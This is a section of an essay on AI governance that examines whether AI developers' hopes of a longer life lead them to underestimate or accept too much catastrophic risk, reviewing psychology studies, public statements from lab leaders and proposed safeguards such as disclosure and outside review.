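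## Do hopes of longer life change developers' decisions?

The people who run AI companies decide how much danger to accept on everyone's behalf, without a public vote. Critics suspect that a wish to live longer distorts those decisions. A developer might read the evidence more hopefully than someone with nothing to gain, and so underestimate the danger. Or a developer might judge the danger correctly but accept more of it than they would if life-extending treatments were going to help only other people.

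Most of today's leaders are young enough to gain by waiting, so self-interest alone does not explain why they would accept too much danger. A wish for longer life would hurry them only if they were also impatient for a better life or if the wish led them to underestimate the danger.

Thinking that the benefits of AGI outweigh its risks is not in itself a bias. Bostrom argues that sound policy has to weigh both. He may well have a personal stake, since he reportedly arranged to have his head preserved, but he published his assumptions and formulas. Several of his simplifications favor speed, including the high death rate and the omission of cryonics, and readers can correct them without knowing what he hopes for. Outsiders can't do this when a company bases its decision to launch on an unpublished estimate.

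### How a large benefit can make a danger look smaller

Useful technologies can be safe or dangerous, but people rarely tolerate a technology that is both useless and dangerous. Among the technologies we keep, risk and benefit should therefore rise together, if they are related at all. However, Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that people who rate an activity as highly beneficial tend to rate it as low in risk, and that both ratings follow their overall opinion of it.

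Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both risks and benefits from a general feeling of liking or disliking. They first asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides. The two ratings were more strongly opposed among students who had about five seconds per item, and so had less time to reason. The correlation between the ratings, calculated for each item, averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, where −1 would mean perfectly opposed and 0 unrelated.

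In a second experiment, 213 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.5 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.3 to 6.0, although the passage did not mention benefits. Individual students were much less consistent. Across all the passages, students' ratings of whichever one the passage left out, risk or benefit, moved in the predicted direction 34% of the time, moved in the opposite direction 22% of the time, and otherwise stayed the same.

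In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about large benefits lowered their rating of the risk by 0.62 points out of ten. Reading that the benefits were small did not make the technologies seem riskier, so playing down the promise of AI might not make anyone more careful. The largest effect was among people who read about serious risks, who lowered their rating of the benefits by one point. People who fear AI may therefore underrate what it could do for medicine.

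The experiments make it plausible that someone who expects AI to defeat aging will see less danger in it. But participants gave ratings on a ten-point scale rather than probabilities, and they were members of the public giving quick answers about familiar technologies. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither they nor the original researchers showed that feelings cause the effect. Most importantly, the passages described benefits to society, so the effect should be just as strong in a developer who hopes AI will cure other people's children as in one who hopes it will extend their own life.

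Research on motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusion one wants, bears more directly on the effect of a personal stake. In 1995 Linda Babcock and three colleagues published an experiment in which pairs of students negotiated over a real lawsuit for $100,000. Both students read the same case file and earned a bonus for correctly guessing what the judge had awarded. When they knew their side before reading, those playing the plaintiff guessed about $18,500 more than those playing the defendant, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $7,000, and 6% failed to settle. The stake apparently affected how they read the evidence. AI developers resemble the first group in that they already know their stake, their own mortality, when they study the evidence.

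In their 1995 paper *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu found that participants showed little tendency to think events more likely when they stood to profit from them. Bias probably has more effect when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is with P(doom). Even a modest bias would matter. With safety progress of 10% a year, a developer who follows Bostrom's basic rule but underestimates P(doom) by a quarter would launch almost three years too early.

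### What is known about AI developers

No published study appears to have measured how much AI developers want to live longer and compared that desire with the risk they would accept. The evidence is indirect, and some kinds deserve much more weight than others.

Investments in longevity companies are the weakest evidence that hopes of longer life change developers' decisions. Sam Altman's investment in Retro is evidence that he would like a longer healthy life, but not that this wish affects what OpenAI releases. Statements that link illness or death to urgency, such as Dario Amodei's account of his father's death, can be a little more informative. Yet in the same interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei said that Anthropic probably appreciates AI's benefits "more than anyone" and that he feels obliged to warn about the risks for exactly that reason. He gives a 25% chance that things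 go really badly, which suggests that large expected benefits don't always make danger look small. But one person can't refute a tendency, and Amodei might have said 40% if he didn't have those hopes.

The journalist Jasmine Sun has held long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading labs. In June 2026 she told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that their reasons for building AI included optimism about humanity's future and a belief that the technology is coming whatever they do. She said some also want to secure their own position before AI creates a "permanent underclass" of people whose labor nobody needs. She did not name longer life as a motive, though "optimism" could easily include it. She also mentioned living forever as part of a utopia that appeals more to the AI industry than to the public.

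*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey that, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, asked AI experts when we should build AGI, with options ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible". The experts also rated statements about AI on a five-point scale. Safety researchers mostly rejected the idea that people overstate catastrophic risks, with an average of 1.6, while academics and engineers averaged more than 3.2. If the survey had also asked respondents how long they wanted to live, it could have shown whether those who wanted AGI sooner also wanted longer lives.

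In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied all 70 public comments and an early list of signatories, which includes Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. About 20 of the comments blame competition or a race, and none mentions aging or a longer life.

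That silence is weak evidence because the signatories were explaining why they might want to slow down, not why they build AI. Anyone desperate for a cure for aging would also have been less likely to sign. Employees' opinions may also differ from what their companies do, as the title of the LessWrong post *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* suggests.

Private documents are better evidence than interviews because people don't write them for the public. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made several public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In September 2017 two of Altman's co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, asked him in an email, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" If people who had worked with him for almost two years were unsure of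 his motives, outsiders should be cautious about claiming to know them. The documents are a skewed sample, because lawyers chose them for a dispute about money and control and had no reason to look for mentions of longer life.

A company's decisions to release, delay or pause should be the best evidence, because the charge is about them. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month, after spending about six months making it safer. Both companies were willing to wait for months, although Altman had declared a personal interest in longevity and Amodei had said little about having one.

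These delays were too short to test the charge. A man in his early forties has about a 0.15% chance of dying in any six months, so a delay of that length would matter little to someone who wanted to live for centuries, but a competitor could gain a large lead in that time. A proposal to wait ten years would be a fairer test, but no company has had to decide on one.

### Competition, money and glory

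Developers could be in the same hurry for other reasons. The motives can be told apart only when they would lead people to act differently. The table shows how a developer with a single dominant motive would be expected to react.

| Main motive | A ten-year slowdown that binds every lab | An equally safe rival gets there sooner | Ordinary medicine stops aging first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living longer oneself | Resists | Welcomes it | Much less hurry |
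| Saving other people's lives | Resists | Welcomes it | Much less hurry |
| Fear of falling behind | Accepts | Tries to catch up | Little change |
| Money | Resists if profits would fall | Tries to catch up | Little change |
| Glory | Accepts if still likely to be first | Tries to catch up | Little change |

Leaders' statements about slowing down fit best with a fear of falling behind. In June 2026 Anthropic called for an international agreement to slow or temporarily pause the development of new models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The next month Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus that the pace of development may soon make a slowdown necessary, but that no lab can risk slowing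 down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do.

But a leader who privately wanted speed could call for such a pact with little risk if he expected it to fail. The calls would be much stronger evidence if a company had accepted limits that put it at a disadvantage, or had agreed to let inspectors check its compliance.

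OpenAI's 2018 charter is relevant to the second situation. In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. This would suit anyone who mainly wanted to live longer, since a cure works equally well whoever discovers it. No leading lab has yet stepped aside for another, and Altman's 2015 email suggests that he cared who built AGI first, though this may only have been because he thought Google would be less careful.

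Some direct evidence suggests that money mattered. In a 2017 journal entry that emerged in Musk's lawsuit, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. Many employees also own shares in their companies. Sun's researchers who feared ending up in an underclass had a financial reason to stay in the industry even if they considered it dangerous.

Haggstrom believes that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money. His main evidence is the last paragraph of *The Adolescence of Technology*, where Amodei writes of courage and nobility in "the darkest circumstances" and ends, "We have no time to lose." Haggstrom thinks the passage shows that Amodei sees himself as a kind of superhero. But the paragraph closes an essay about the dangers of AI, so the urgency could just as well be about preventing them. One grand ending is also weak evidence of a person's character, because many writers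 who hold no position of power end their work the same way.

Perhaps developers believe the danger is small or manageable. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast made about AI. They collected 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The two sides differed mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what, and much less in their values. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both considered human extinction unacceptable, but they disagreed about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

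If optimists were knowingly accepting more danger for the sake of longer lives, the study would probably have found more disagreement about values. It is therefore mild evidence that they don't accept too much risk, at least among podcast guests. But it cannot rule out that they underestimate the risk, because motivated reasoning would make their forecasts more optimistic. Koçak and colleagues note that the reasons people give in public may differ from the ones that persuaded them.

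### People who do not fit the theory

The LessWrong post *Focusing on longevity research as a way to avoid the AI* proposed curing aging first so that people would no longer feel they had nothing to lose. A commenter replied, "There is no evidence that anti-aging is psychologically what's driving the AI race". That is a little too strong given the indirect evidence, but several prominent people don't fit the simple theory that hopes of longer life drive the race.

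Eliezer Yudkowsky hates death and has signed up for cryonics, but he wants a worldwide halt to AGI development. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares call it "madness" to build superintelligence while accepting that it would probably kill us. They compare it to jumping off a cliff because one feels unwell at high altitude. Yudkowsky eventually saw the danger, though his wish to defeat death may have delayed him, since he was once in a hurry to build superintelligence himself.

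Hope of a longer life does not seem to have blinded Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, to the risks of AI. In 2018 he donated $2.4 million to the SENS Research Foundation, which works on reversing aging. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from AI, cryptocurrency that it valued at about $665 million. He has since proposed that governments prepare the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two if AI becomes too dangerous.

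Musk thinks people should not live for a very long time and has put the chance of extinction as high as 20%, yet he founded an AI company and joined the race. Sun also met influential people in AI who did not care whether humans stay in charge, or even preferred that they did not. One of them worried that after AGI "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be "running the show". Sun does not think this view is common in the labs, but someone who holds it can want superintelligence without hoping for a longer life.

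These cases show that some people who badly want to live longer are not reckless, and that some reckless people don't have that wish. They don't show whether the wish makes recklessness more likely, just as finding some smokers who reach 90 doesn't show whether smoking shortens lives. Public figures with unusual views are also a poor sample. Detecting a tendency would require comparing many developers who differ in how much they want to live longer but are otherwise alike.

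### An experiment with half a cure

Asking developers how long they want to live and what they think P(doom) is would not establish whether hopes of longer life change their decisions. People who expect AI to kill everyone may have stopped hoping for long lives because of that fear, rather than becoming fearful because they lacked hope. Older people might also differ from younger ones for many other reasons. Someone who wants to save everyone else would also act much like someone who wants to save himself, as the first two rows of the table suggest.

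An experiment could separate the two. All participants would read the same description of a new AI system and its safety test results. They would also read that, if all goes well, the system will produce a treatment that reverses aging in the half of humanity that carries a common gene variant, and that the treatment will work for their own partners, parents and children. The researchers would tell a randomly chosen half of the participants to imagine that they carry the variant, and the rest to imagine that they do not. The groups would then differ only in the participants' own prospects, because the number of people saved and the benefit to their families would be the same.

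The participants would give their P(doom) and the highest P(doom) at which they would launch the system. If those who expected to benefit gave a lower P(doom) than the others on the same evidence, their personal stake would be leading them to underestimate the danger. If they gave the same P(doom) but a higher limit, their stake would be leading them to accept more danger. The researchers should also ask participants, several weeks earlier, how long they want to live. If the difference were largest among those who had wanted to live much longer, the hope of a longer life would be the likely cause.

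If participants' answers had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a study of about 800 people would have a good chance of detecting a five-point effect. Finding that many should be possible, since AIWI, an organization that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, is already running an anonymous survey of employees at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AIWI checks that respondents work at these companies and promises not to rank them, which gives respondents less reason to make their employer look good.

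An experiment like this could show a tendency among employees, but there are too few heads of leading labs to study statistically. Researchers could instead ask them for private, dated forecasts that can soon be checked, such as whether outside testers will break a new model's safeguards within a month. Independent forecasters would answer the same questions. A leader who was regularly more optimistic than both the forecasters and the results would have a bias that matters, though nobody could tell whether it came from hope, money or pride. Both methods are limited because hypothetical answers and small forecasts have no stakes, whereas a real launch decision involves billions of dollars and perhaps everyone's life.

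### Safeguards and their costs

Companies and governments don't need to wait for such a study, because most safeguards against this bias would also work against greed or vanity.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Carlsmith opens *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* by saying that he works at Anthropic and is speaking only for himself. A similar note about hoping for a longer life would be less informative, because almost everyone would prefer not to die soon. Executives could reasonably disclose investments in longevity companies, but asking about their illnesses, genes or cryonics contracts would invade their privacy for little benefit. It would be more useful for them to publish, before each major launch, their estimate of P(doom) and the highest value they would accept. Others could then check the estimate and argue about the limit. Publishing these figures would bring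 the company bad publicity and could hurt it in court, where anyone suing it could cite a written estimate of a 10% chance of killing everyone.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar and earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this conflict suggested about $24 on average, compared with about $20 from those who did not. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough and ended up worse off. Disclosure can leave advisers feeling free to exaggerate, so it should come with an independent check.

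Recusal is easy in a narrow conflict of interest such as Altman's over Retro, but everyone has a stake in an AGI launch that might save or kill everyone. A rule that excluded only people who admitted to wanting a longer life would encourage people to hide that wish. It would also give more influence to the people Sun met who do not mind whether humans remain in charge, and their lack of a personal stake is little reason to prefer them.

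A company can reduce bias without removing anyone. In a later experiment with the same lawsuit, Babcock and her colleagues asked some students to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before negotiating. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. A lab could require its leaders to write the strongest argument that a launch would end in disaster. This would take them a few days, and the main danger is that it would become a formality.

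Letting outsiders decide offers more protection, and the two possible biases call for different outsiders. Independent technical experts with full access to the system and no shares in the company could estimate P(doom). An elected government, or several acting together, could set the highest acceptable risk. Developers would supply the facts but decide neither question. Experts already support part of this. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed 51 specialists, some of them from the labs, for its *New Survey*, and 98% agreed that labs should let third parties audit their models.

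Outside review would delay AGI, which matters on a person-affecting view because people now alive would die in the meantime. If AGI would prevent as many deaths as Bostrom assumes, a three-month review would lead to about 14 million more deaths, or 0.17% of the people now alive. The review would still be worthwhile if it lowered P(doom) by about 0.2 percentage points. Like a pause, it would have to apply to every leading lab.

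Outsiders have biases too. A regulator who approves a disastrous launch will be blamed if anyone survives, but few people will blame one who delays a safe launch by five years, because the deaths in those years will mostly be attributed to ordinary illnesses. Reviewers should therefore have to publish estimates of both the deaths each delay would cause and the risk it would remove.
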